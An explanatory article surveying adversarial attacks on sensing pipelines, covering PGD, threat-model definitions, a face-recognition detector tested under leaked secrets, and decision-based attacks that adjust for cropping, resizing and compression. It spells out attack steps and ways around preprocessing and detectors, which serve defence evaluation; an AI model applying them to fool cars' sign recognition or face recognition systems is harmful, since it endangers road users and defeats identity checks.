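# Defending a sensing pipeline against adversarial input: where the defence stands and what the attacker knows

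## Sensing pipelines, adversarial inputs and threat models

A sensing pipeline is a chain of hardware and software that makes decisions from measurements of the physical world. A sensor records light, distance or sound, preprocessing cleans and reshapes the data, and a neural network interprets the result, for instance by naming the object in front of a car. Researchers have known since 2013 that a small, computed change to a deep network's input can make it give a wrong answer. Many papers have since studied how attackers can produce such changes and how designers can resist them.

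### From a road scene to a decision

When a car approaches a stop sign, its camera lens focuses light reflected from the sign onto an image sensor, which *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021) describes as a grid of photodiodes, each converting light into electric charge. A photodiode cannot tell colours apart, so manufacturers cover the grid with a mosaic of colour filters. The most common mosaic, the Bayer pattern, has two green filters, one red and one blue in every block of four pixels. The sensor reads out the grid a row at a time, amplifies each pixel's voltage and passes it to an analog-to-digital converter, which rounds it to one of a fixed number of levels. The sensor stage ends with this digital output, which *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) calls a RAW image. It holds one number per pixel, and each number describes only one colour.

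Everything between the raw reading and the network's input is preprocessing. In a camera most of it happens in the image signal processor (ISP), the hardware or software that turns the raw reading into an ordinary colour image. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) gives the usual steps in approximate order:

- The ISP subtracts the black level, the value that the sensor reports in darkness.
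- Demosaicing estimates the two missing colours at each pixel from the neighbouring pixels.
- White balance scales the colour channels so that grey surfaces look grey under the light of the scene.
- Colour correction converts the sensor's own colours to a standard colour space.
- Tone mapping squeezes a wide range of brightness into the narrower range of an ordinary image.

The pipeline then crops or shrinks the image to the size the network accepts, and sometimes compresses it. The network scores each class of object, and the class with the highest score determines whether the car brakes.

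Real hardware doesn't separate these stages so neatly. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a survey of camera security in self-driving cars, points out that many sensor chips correct defective pixels, remove noise or adjust tones before the data leave the chip. These steps still count as preprocessing because they act on digital values. The survey also describes a feedback loop in which software further down the chain uses the finished image to set the exposure for later frames.

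A LiDAR unit replaces a camera's lens and pixel array with a laser and a receiver. It sends out short pulses and times their return, so an echo after 200 nanoseconds means a surface about 30 metres away. Preprocessing discards stray points and sorts the rest into a grid, and a network then finds cars and pedestrians among them.

In a microphone, sound pressure moves a diaphragm, a circuit turns the movement into a voltage, and a converter samples that voltage thousands of times a second. Preprocessing typically cuts the samples into short frames and measures how strong each frequency is in each frame. The network then outputs a transcript or a command.

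One notation covers all three. Let w be the state of the world, s the sensor stage, t the preprocessing stage and f the network. The raw reading is s(w), the network's input is x = t(s(w)), and the decision is f(t(s(w))).

Much of the literature studies f alone. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note that a common assumption, often unstated, is that the attacker directly edits the network's input features, which for images are the pixels of x. In practice, few attackers of a car's camera can do that. Kühr and colleagues sorted 42 security papers by the part of the camera pipeline they addressed, and only five addressed the layer that contains the ISP.

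The omission matters because a pattern that fools f has to survive t first. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks*, Khalid, Hanif and Shafique (2021) tested four standard attacks on an image classifier with a simple smoothing filter between the altered image and the network. The filter made all four attacks much less effective, but stronger smoothing eventually blurred the features that the network needed, and accuracy fell again. Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) report in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* that an ISP can destroy an adversarial pattern, but can also amplify one or introduce a new one.

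### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong label, and they found one for every sample they tried on every network they studied. Random noise did far less harm, so the direction of a change evidently matters much more than its size. On handwritten digits, computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

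Carlini and colleagues give the usual formal definition. An input x′ is an adversarial example for a natural input x if the network misclassifies x′ and the distance between x and x′ is at most ε, the perturbation budget. The distance is limited because a small enough change should not alter what the picture shows. Without this limit, an attacker could succeed by replacing the stop sign with a photograph of a tree.

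Two common distances are the L-infinity norm, which is the size of the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes (the ordinary Euclidean length). If an attacker adds 0.03 to one pixel, subtracts 0.04 from another and leaves the rest alone, the L-infinity norm of the change is 0.04 and the L2 norm is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.

L2 and L-infinity budgets permit very different changes to a whole image. In an image of 10,000 values, shifting every value by 0.01 gives an L2 norm of 1 and an L-infinity norm of 0.01. Turning one white pixel black gives a value of 1 under both norms. An L2 budget of 1 therefore permits both changes, while an L-infinity budget of 0.01 permits only the first.

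In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation for why such a faint change can do damage. It starts from a single weighted sum of n inputs. If the weights have an average magnitude m and the attacker shifts every input by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum grows by ε × m × n. With ε = 0.01, m = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the sum grows by 10, though no single input has moved by more than 0.01. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same effect to appear. They made GoogLeNet, an image classifier, change its label for a photograph by altering each pixel value by no more than the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

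Norm budgets are a simplification, and Carlini and colleagues call them a highly limited model of real threats. They defend their use on the grounds that a system that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. That seems right for a classifier on its own but less certain for a sensing pipeline, since an attacker who can only alter the scene may be unable to produce in x the pattern that would defeat f. A budget on x restricts someone who edits the network's input, and a budget on s(w) restricts someone who edits the raw image. Neither fits an attacker with a sticker, who can change a small patch of the sign as much as they like but cannot control the viewing angle or the light.

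### Counting the errors

Evaluations often report three numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs that the system classifies correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that cause the error the attacker intended.

Robust accuracy and attack success rate both depend on which inputs are counted. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right, and an attack then turns 300 of those 900 into errors while the 100 it already got wrong stay wrong. Robust accuracy is 60% over all images, but 67% over the images that were correct before the attack. The attack success rate is 33% over those 900 images, but 40% over all 1,000 if every wrong answer counts as a success. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the original input must have been classified correctly,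 so a figure without this detail is hard to compare with any other.

A robust accuracy figure is even less useful when it is reported without the attack used to measure it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network to resist attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Over the same full set of test images, the network's accuracy was 46% against the strongest attackers, who could see inside it, and 64% against attackers who could not. Robust accuracy measured with a particular attack is also only an upper bound, because a better attack might lower it.

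### What a gradient tells an attacker

During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to lower the loss. The loss measures error and is high when the network gives the correct label a low score. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss.

The attacker can do this using the gradient, a list with one entry for each input value. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. If the entries for two pixels are 2.0 and −0.5, brightening the first and darkening the second would both raise the loss. Shifting each by 0.01 would raise it by about 0.01 × 2.0 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.025. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole list in one pass, so the attacker does not have to test the pixels one by one.

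Goodfellow and colleagues built the simplest attack of this kind, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every value by the full budget in the direction that the gradient indicates. A gradient, however, describes only the immediate neighbourhood of an input, and a single large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. In the form that Mądry and colleagues use, the update is:

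xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₖ, y) ) )

- xₖ is the altered input after k steps, and xₖ₊₁ is the next version.
- L is the loss, θ stands for the network's parameters, and y is the correct label.
- ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
- sign keeps only the direction for each value, +1 or −1 (or 0 where the gradient is zero).
- α is the step size.
- Π is the projection, which moves any value that has left the permitted set back to the nearest permitted point.

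A pixel that starts at 0.50, with an L-infinity budget of 0.03 and a step of 0.01, moves to 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 if the gradient stays positive. A fourth step would take it to 0.54, but the projection returns it to 0.53. A targeted attack aims at a particular wrong label. The attacker puts that label in place of y and subtracts the step instead of adding it, to lower the loss for that label.

Attackers usstart PGD from a random point within the budget and repeat it from several such points, in case one run gets stuck. To test how much the starting point mattered, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered closely, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist. *Adversarial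 Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

PGD needs a usable gradient at every stage between the attacker's change and the decision. The network f provides one by design, but a hardware ISP does not, because its modules are proprietary, closed to the user and not differentiable (*All You Need is RAW*, 2021).

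### Threat models

A defence can be evaluated only against a specified attacker. A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge. Carlini and colleagues regard it as part of the defence itself, because without one no experiment could disprove the defender's claim.

An attacker may want to cause any error or one particular error. Any wrong label will do for an attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign, but one who wants the car to speed up needs the label of a speed-limit sign, which is harder to obtain. Other attackers want to leave the camera with nothing to classify, which a strong light aimed at the lens can do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, separates attacks on a system's availability from attacks on its integrity, which include adversarial examples.

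An attacker's capability covers what they can change, by how much and at what point in the pipeline, and whether they can submit inputs and watch the outputs. Adversarial examples require control over data at the time of use. Tampering with the training data is a different capability and requires different defences.

Knowledge ranges from the whole system (white-box) through some stated part of it (gray-box) to nothing of the inside (black-box).

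Two results can be compared only if all three parts match. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning in physical systems, warns against comparing success rates from different threat models or objectives, since those rates measure different risks.

The designer of a pipeline has to decide whether to put the defence in s, t or f and what to assume the attacker knows, and each decision depends on the other. Khalid and colleagues' filter withstood attacks that did not take it into account. Phan and colleagues attacked pipelines with full access to the classifier, but they could only run the ISPs, not inspect them. They trained a small network to imitate each ISP, computed gradients through the imitation, and reached a fooling rate of 92% against a specific ISP. Earlier work had proposed some of the processing steps inside such ISPs as defences.

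## What the attacker knows: white-box, gray-box and black-box

Researchers usually describe an attacker's knowledge as white-box, gray-box or black-box. The NIST taxonomy defines all three terms, but papers use them in conflicting ways. Depending on the usage, the same defence's robust accuracy can change from about 80% to almost zero.

### The NIST definitions

In their NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attack as one where the attacker has full knowledge of the machine learning system, including its training data, its architecture (the arrangement of the network's layers) and its hyperparameters (the settings chosen for training). Few real attackers know this much, but evaluators assume it to test the system against the worst case. The definition also includes adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence in order to defeat it, so a white-box attacker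 in this sense knows the defence as well as the network.

A black-box attacker knows very little or nothing about the system. They may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs, as any customer can, which is why Vassilev and colleagues call these attacks the most practical. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021), a review of attacks on systems that interpret body signals, gives the example of someone who buys a commercial brain–computer interface and tries to attack it.

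Gray-box covers the range in between, for which the taxonomy gives examples instead of a single definition. An attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters, or the model and its parameters but not the training data. They might also have data similar to the training data and know the feature representation, the form in which data reaches the model. In a sensing pipeline, knowledge of the feature representation is knowledge about preprocessing. For example, knowing that a speech recogniser receives the strength of each frequency in short frames tells an attacker something about t but nothing about f.

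### Incompatible uses of "gray-box"

Many papers that propose defences use "gray-box" for an attacker who knows the network but is unaware of the defence, a case that none of the NIST examples describes. *DAFAR* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2021) attaches a second network that rebuilds the input from the classifier's internal features, and it flags the input as adversarial if the rebuilt version differs greatly from the original. Its gray-box attacker has full knowledge of the unprotected classifier but does not know that anything is attached to it. *Adversarial Defense based on Structure-to-Signal Autoencoders* (Folz, Palacio and colleagues, 2018) uses the label in the same way. Its defence places an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, in front of the classifier. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the same definition.

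In other papers, the attacker knows the defence but not the weights (the network's learned parameters). *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019) tests a defence built on JPEG compression against several attackers. One of its gray-box attackers knows the architecture and the defence's settings but not the weights or the training procedure, so it has to train substitute networks to attack. These attacks lowered the system's accuracy but could not make it output a wrong label chosen by the attacker.

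In another group of papers, the attacker lacks only a key, a secret value that determines what the defence does to each input. The gray-box attacker in *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (2023) knows the architecture, the training data and how the key-based mechanism works, and has the public pre-trained models, but does not know the key. *Adversarial Defense via Image Denoising with Chaotic Encryption* (2022) also keeps the key private, but divides its gray-box attackers into dark, medium and light.

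In the review of physiological computing, the gray-box attacker knows the training data but not the architecture. *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists one attacker who knows the network but not the defence and another who knows the defence but not the network. It treats the second as a variant of gray-box.

The meanings of "white-box" and "black-box" also vary between papers. *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) defines a white-box attacker as one who has full access to the target model but is unaware of the defence. Liu and colleagues call this attacker gray-box. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) applies "white-box" to an attacker who lacks the key, on the grounds that cryptography also permits a small secret if its owner can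 easily replace it and nobody can extract it. In his lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow complained that papers use "black box" inconsistently and asked researchers to specify the access they allow the attacker.

### One camera, three gray-box tests

An invented example shows how much depends on the definition. A toll operator's camera photographs each vehicle, and a network labels it a car, a van or a lorry. As a defence, the operator first passes every image through a filter that divides it into squares and smooths each square by a different amount, set by a secret list of numbers, the key. The network has a standard architecture, but the operator trained its weights privately. An evaluator wants to measure gray-box robust accuracy against small changes to the image that enters the filter.

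If "gray-box" means that the attacker does not know about the defence, the evaluator gives the attacker the network and its weights but does not mention the filter. The attacker runs PGD on the network alone, and the evaluator then passes the resulting images through the filter and the network and counts the errors. This measures whether the filter destroys adversarial patterns that were not designed to survive it.

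If "gray-box" means that the attacker lacks only the network's weights, the evaluator gives the attacker the architecture, the training images, the filter and the key. The attacker trains their own network, computes image changes that defeat the filter and that network together, and submits the changed images to the operator's system. The outcome depends mostly on how similar the two separately trained networks are, so the evaluator learns little about the filter.

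In a gray-box test where the attacker lacks only the key, the evaluator gives the attacker everything else. The attacker makes up a key, runs PGD through the filter with that key and through the real network, and hopes that the resulting image also works against the operator's key. This test measures how much the choice of key matters. If every key smooths the image in roughly the same way, keeping the key secret gives little protection.

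Suppose the three tests give robust accuracies of 80%, 55% and 20% over all images. The operator could truthfully publish any of them as gray-box robust accuracy.

A defence's accuracy can depend heavily on what the attacker knows. In *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020) trained an autoencoder to rebuild images so that the classifier's scores stay the same, which tends to remove adversarial patterns. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with a classifier that was 93% accurate on the test images. Against two strong attacks, with the attacker knowing the classifier but not the autoencoder, the defended system classified 80% to 84% of the full test set correctly. When the same attacks also used the autoencoder's gradients, accuracy fell to almost zero.

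Vacanti and Van Looveren then reused those last attack images but replaced the autoencoder with a copy saved earlier in its training. Accuracy recovered to 68% under one attack and 74% under the other. The attacker knew the design of the defence and had weights from the same training run, but not the exact weights in use. These two results and the earlier one above 80% each count as gray-box under some definition.

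Liu and colleagues mainly considered attackers who do not know the defence, arguing that confidentiality and product packaging make it difficult to learn everything about a model and its defences. This is true of many products, but it is an odd reason here because their attacker already has the complete classifier. Someone who can extract a network's weights from a sealed product will probably notice a second network attached to it. *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness* makes the same assumption and concedes that an attacker is unlikely to have the parameters. Liu and colleagues report accuracy near 100% on CIFAR-10 images that their classifier had originally got right, half of them clean and half attacked. They ran no white-box test, so the figure does not show how the defence performs against an attacker who has found the second network.

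### What can be known at each stage

A list of what the attacker knows is clearer than any of the three labels. Goodfellow's lecture included one under the heading "Fifty Shades of Gray Box Attacks". It covers whether the attacker knows the task, the learning algorithm, the details of that algorithm and the learned parameters. It also covers whether they can submit test inputs and whether they then see only the chosen class or the probabilities too, though these are capabilities more than knowledge. The list describes a network that receives finished data, so a sensing pipeline needs additional entries for the stages before the network.

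| Stage | What the attacker may know | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The sensor model and its settings, such as exposure or sampling rate | Obtain the same sensor and check whether a change to the scene reaches the raw reading |
| Preprocessing | The steps, their order and their parameters | Reproduce or imitate t, and design a change that survives it |
| Network | The architecture | Train a similar network and attack that one |
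| Network | The weights | Compute the exact gradient of f |
| Network | The training data | Train a network that is likely to make similar mistakes |
| Any | That a defence exists, where it is and how it works | Aim the attack at the defence as well as the network |
| Any | Random values | Reproduce the defence exactly if the values are fixed, as a key is; fresh values cannot be known in advance |

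Some of these facts are much easier to obtain than others. Someone who buys a camera can open it and often read the sensor's part number. Weights are easier to protect, and *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* points out that a manufacturer can keep them in a trusted execution environment (a protected area of a processor) or behind an online service. An attacker may also know only part of what one row covers. For example, they may know which sensor a car uses but not the exposure for a particular frame, because the car's software adjusts it continually.

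With the table, the toll operator's evaluator can replace "gray-box" with a phrase such as "knows the architecture and weights but not that a filter exists". A reader can then judge whether such an attacker is plausible and see which entries the evaluator never considered. For instance, the evaluator didn't state in any of the three toll camera tests whether the attacker knows anything about the sensor.

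### Who moves first

Besides what the attacker knows, it matters who moves first. Goodfellow asks whether the attacker or the defender has to commit first. If the attacker does, the defender can train the network on the attack or design preprocessing to remove it, and usually wins. Goodfellow considered this case not much more interesting than data augmentation, in which engineers add altered copies of images to the training set. If the defender commits first, the attacker can study the finished defence and design an attack for it. Goodfellow called this case extremely difficult and the main reason the problem remained unsolved.

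In a white-box test, the defender moves first. When the attacker doesn't know about the defence, the attacker effectively moves first, even if engineers built the defence years earlier, because the attack images are final before the defence processes them. The simple smoothing filter that Khalid and colleagues tested had the advantage of moving second against the four attacks it weakened.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) describes much of the reported progress in white-box robustness as illusory but accepts that defences against black-box attacks had improved. On the black-box improvement, it cites a competition at the NIPS machine learning conference in which attackers had no access to the model and did not know which defence they faced.

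The manufacturer of a sensing pipeline normally chooses a defence before the attacker chooses an attack. Once a car is on sale, an attacker can buy one and experiment on it for as long as they like. The manufacturer can respond by changing the preprocessing or the network in a software update. Replacing the sensors in cars already sold is slower and far more expensive, so a defence that depends on sensor hardware may have to withstand years of study without any change.

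### A face recognition defence under successive leaks

Xie, Luo and Lu (2023), in *A Random-patch based Defense Strategy Against Physical Attacks for Face Recognition Systems*, measured how one defence weakens as the attacker learns more of its secrets. The attacks simulate a person wearing a printed pattern on a hat or glasses to avoid recognition or pass for someone else. The researchers added the patterns to photographs digitally, so the experiment did not test how printing and photographing the patterns would affect the attacks.

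Xie and colleagues defend a face recognition model with a detector that checks each photograph first. It cuts the face into nine patches at randomly chosen boundaries, and a small network classifies each patch separately. The detector rejects the photograph if any patch looks suspicious. An attacker therefore has to get nine patches past the network, rather than one whole face, without knowing where the boundaries will fall. For comparison, the researchers also trained one detector that checks the whole face and another that uses nine equal patches.

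They trained all the detectors on ordinary faces and on attacks against the face recognition model alone. They then tested them against three attackers:

- One attacker knew the face recognition model but nothing about the detector.
- Another also knew the detection strategy, for instance that it used random patches, but not which network judged them. This attacker built patterns against a detector with one type of network, and Xie and colleagues tested the patterns on detectors with other types.
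- The best-informed attacker knew the strategy and the detector's own network, weights included.

The results are false acceptance rates, here the share of all attack photographs that the detector accepted. The ranges include results for hats, glasses and several types of detector network.

| Detector | Detector unknown | Strategy leaked | Strategy and model leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole face | 0–0.19% | 3.30–46.58% | 100% (hat), 99.14% (glasses) |
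| Nine equal patches | 0% | 0–0.10% | 95.25% (hat), 68.63% (glasses) |
| Nine random patches | 0% | 0–3.80% | 59.13% (hat), 36.50% (glasses) |

All the detectors look nearly perfect against an attacker who does not know they exist, so that test is no use for choosing between them. When the attacker knows the defence strategy but not the model, equal patches do slightly better than random ones, which Xie and colleagues attribute to stronger attack images in the random-patch test. When the attacker knows the model too, random patches are clearly better. A designer who tested only against an attacker who knew the strategy might have picked equal patches, which let through 95% of the hat attacks when the attacker also knew the model.

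The figures for the leaked model probably understate the danger. Xie and colleagues tested it with only the lowest of three values for the setting that controls how much weight the attack gives to fooling the detector relative to its other aims. In a separate test with a leaked strategy, raising this setting a hundredfold increased the false acceptance rate of one random-patch detector from 0% to 3.14% for hats and from 0.57% to 9.13% for glasses. An attacker who had the leaked model and used a higher value might well get more than 59% of hat patterns past the random patches.

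Xie and colleagues follow earlier papers in using "white-box" for an attacker who knows only the face recognition model. Their introduction reports 100% detection accuracy against white-box attacks, which is correct under that definition. Under the NIST definition, the white-box result is in the last column of the table.

### Does white-box robustness cover every weaker attacker?

Vacanti and Van Looveren state a common view that security against white-box attacks implies security against all less powerful gray-box and black-box attacks. If this is true, a designer needs to run only the white-box test.

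The argument for it is short. Suppose two attackers have the same goal and the same capabilities, and one knows everything the other knows and more. The better-informed attacker can carry out any attack that the other can, simply by ignoring the extra information. Let A(K) be the set of attacks available to an attacker with knowledge K, and let R(a) be the system's robust accuracy under attack a. The best attack is the one that leaves robust accuracy lowest:

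R*(K) = the minimum of R(a) over all attacks a in A(K)

If K′ contains everything in K, then A(K′) contains every attack in A(K). A minimum over a larger set cannot be higher, so R*(K′) ≤ R*(K). A system that withstands the best white-box attack therefore also withstands attackers who know less.

The argument can be used to rank two attackers only if one knows everything the other knows, which is often not true of gray-box attackers. On the toll camera, one attacker has the weights but doesn't know about the filter, while another has the filter and its key but not the weights. Neither could copy the other's attack, so a defence that works well against one may still fail against the other.

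A more serious limitation is that nobody measures R*(K). An evaluator runs a particular attack and measures R(a), which may be much higher. Suppose the best white-box attack on a system would leave 20% of images correctly classified, but the evaluator runs PGD and finds 60%. A black-box attack might then leave 45%. The ordering still holds, because the white-box attacker could have run the same black-box attack, but the result shows that PGD was not the strongest attack available.

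Folz and colleagues report a case of this. When they computed attacks using gradients through both the autoencoder and the classifier, none completely fooled the defended system, even at the largest changes tested. They then computed attacks on the classifier alone and fed the results to the defended system. Against the fast gradient sign method, and a version that repeats it in small steps, the defended classifiers did no better than unprotected ones. The repeated version cut one classifier's accuracy on the ImageNet photograph collection from 75% to zero with a modest change to the images. Only the third method, an optimisation attack by Carlini and Wagner, worked better when it used the autoencoder's gradients.

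Folz and colleagues call the attack on the bare classifier "White-Box+" and present it as simulating a hypothetical attacker who has found a way around the autoencoder. But the attack requires only the classifier, which their gray-box attacker has by definition. In their own gray-box experiment, the attacker instead computed changes through the autoencoder, and the defender then removed the autoencoder before classifying the image. Accuracy under the repeated attack of the same size was 67%. An attacker who does not know about the autoencoder would most obviously attack the classifier directly, which reduced accuracy to zero.

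An attacker can also have knowledge and not use it. Vacanti and Van Looveren's system includes a score that flags suspicious images, and the score remained useful against their white-box attacks, though less so than before. The attacker had access to the score but tried only to make the classifier mislabel the rebuilt image, so the result does not show how well the score would work against an attacker who also tried to keep it low.

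Several papers use the expected ordering of attack strength to test the evaluation itself. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) reasons that white-box attacks should outperform black-box attacks because black-box attacks are a subset of them. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) concludes that if black-box attacks prove stronger, the white-box attack was weak. The usual suspected cause is gradient masking, in which the defence makes the gradient useless to the attacker but does not remove the adversarial inputs, so attacks that don't use the gradient are unaffected.

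Black-box attacks do sometimes beat white-box attacks in practice. *Square Attack* (2019) introduced a black-box method that alters the image by random search and keeps the changes that help. It reports that, in later work, the method beat the white-box attacks on all nine models tested on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In one of the paper's own MNIST comparisons, the white-box attack PGD needed 10,000 random restarts to be competitive. An evaluator who ran PGD with only a few restarts would have reported a robust accuracy that was too high.

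*Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) gives an example of a defence that passes the check for gradient masking. A black-box attack that estimated the gradient numerically from the classifier's outputs did much worse than PGD with the exact gradient. Attacks built on substitute networks needed larger changes to the input than white-box attacks did. The exact gradient evidently helped the attacker, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the measured robustness.

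If a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, the white-box attack was not the best available. Passing this check is weaker evidence, because both attacks may be poor. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) argues that evaluators should demonstrate robustness to both kinds of attack, but notes that a form of gradient masking can also stop black-box attacks that rely on the system's output scores. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) therefore goes too far when it treats similar success rates as a sign of genuine robustness. Its two named black-box attacks succeeded 24.3% and 18.7% of the time, with limits of 5,000 and 3,000 queries, and it describes its black-box success rates as comparable to or lower than those of gradient attacks. This rules out one warning sign, but a better attack of either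 kind could still succeed more often.

A white-box attack can be weak in more ways when its target is a sensing pipeline. An evaluator who computes only the gradient of f leaves out the filter, the ISP and the sensor, even with complete documentation of all three. If a white-box evaluation produced a much lower fooling rate than Phan and colleagues achieved on the same pipeline without seeing inside its ISP, the evaluator would need to try a stronger attack before anyone relied on the result.

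## How an outside attacker learns about a pipeline

A black-box attacker, who starts with only the finished product, may become a gray-box attacker by submitting inputs, watching the outputs and working out part of what happens inside. How much they learn depends mainly on how many inputs they can submit and how clearly they can see the results. A few hundred queries can reveal the preprocessing of an online image classifier, while someone testing a car's sign recognition may get one coarse answer per drive.

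### Attacks without the gradient

PGD and similar attacks need the network's gradient. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) distinguishes three kinds of attack that do not need it: transfer-based, score-based and decision-based.

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on a substitute network of their own, as in the toll camera example, and submits them to the real system. Examples that fool several substitutes at once are more likely to succeed, and Brendel and colleagues cite success rates of up to 100% in some settings. The attacker needs no queries to compute the examples, but does need to know something about the training data. An attacker without that knowledge can generate artificial inputs, have the target label them and train the substitute on those labels. By 2017, researchers had made this work on simple datasets such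 as handwritten digits but had not shown that it worked on varied photographs.

Score-based attacks require a system that returns confidence scores, such as "stop sign, 90%". The attacker estimates the gradient by changing the input and comparing the scores. If raising one pixel value by 0.01 lowers the stop-sign score from 0.900 to 0.895, the slope for that value is −0.5. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so testing them one at a time is slow, and attackers usually change many together. Randomness in the system makes the estimate much harder, because two identical queries can return different scores.

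A decision-based attack uses only the final answer, such as "stop sign". Many products reveal nothing more. The difficulty is that almost every small change to a correctly classified image leaves the label as it was, so the attacker gets no hint about which direction to try. Brendel and colleagues solved this with the Boundary Attack, which works backwards from an error:

1. The attacker starts from an image that already gets a wrong label. Random noise will often do, or any picture of the target class if the attack is targeted.
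2. They move this image a short, random distance sideways, staying equally far from the original photograph, and then slightly closer to the original.
3. They submit the result and keep it if the label is still wrong. Otherwise they go back and try another direction.
4. They repeat this many times, adjusting the step sizes as they go, until they can get no closer.

Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack with gradient-based attacks on 250 ImageNet photographs. On ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the Boundary Attack's median squared change per value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷. The median was 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for Carlini and Wagner's attack, both of which had full access to the gradient. The Boundary Attack also worked on two commercial services that recognise brands and celebrities, whose internal workings the researchers could not see.

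HopSkipJump, a later decision-based attack, uses its queries more efficiently. It adds many small random shifts to an image near the boundary and records which ones produce the wrong label. It then flips the sign of the shifts that don't and averages all the shifts to estimate the gradient from labels alone.

### Why preprocessing wastes queries

Researchers had mostly tested decision-based attacks on networks without any preprocessing. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, added ordinary preprocessing to an ImageNet classifier and found that the attacks became much weaker. Their attacker could submit images of any size but saw only the label. Against the network alone, a standard attack needed an average L2 change of 3.7 to cause an error. When the system first resized or compressed the image, the average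 rose to 28.5. Neither tuning the attack's settings nor running it for longer made it as effective as it was against the network alone.

Sitawarin and colleagues attribute this to most preprocessing being many-to-one. If two images a and b give the same processed image, so that t(a) = t(b), the network gives both the same label and the attacker learns nothing from the second query. For example, rounding pixels to 4 bits leaves 16 brightness levels about 0.067 apart. Decision-based attacks rely on small changes, but shifting a pixel by 0.01 usually leaves its rounded value unchanged.

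Cropping is the easiest case to calculate. Many systems cut an image of 256 by 256 pixels down to its central 224 by 224. The full image has 65,536 pixels and the network receives 50,176 of them, so the other 23% have no effect on the label. An attacker who doesn't know about the crop changes these border pixels anyway. If every pixel changes by the same amount c, the L2 norm of the whole change is √(65,536 × c²) = 256c, while the part that reaches the network has a norm of only 224c. The attacker's total change is therefore 256/224 = 1.14 times as large as it needs to be. The measurements agree well with this. HopSkipJump needed an average change of 3.6 without the crop and 4.2 with it, an increase of 17%. For the other attacks, the increase was between 12% and 16%.

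An attacker who knows about the crop can avoid the penalty by attacking only the central square and then putting it back inside the original border. With this method, HopSkipJump's average change returned to 3.6. For resizing, the attacker shrinks their own copy of the image to the network's input size and attacks the small version, which the system passes through unchanged. They then compute the smallest change to the full-size image that makes it shrink to the successful small one. Image-scaling attacks, by contrast, exploit the resizing step itself. Rounding and compression do not allow this shortcut, so the attacker favours random shifts that survive the preprocessing.

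The table gives the average L2 change that HopSkipJump needed to cause any error, measured on the image the attacker submits. The attack needed a change of 3.6 against the network alone.

| Preprocessing | Attacker ignores it | Attacker allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| Crop, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resize, 1024 to 224 pixels, keeping single pixels (nearest) | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resize, 1024 to 224 pixels, averaging neighbours (bilinear) | 25.5 | 6.0 |
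| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |

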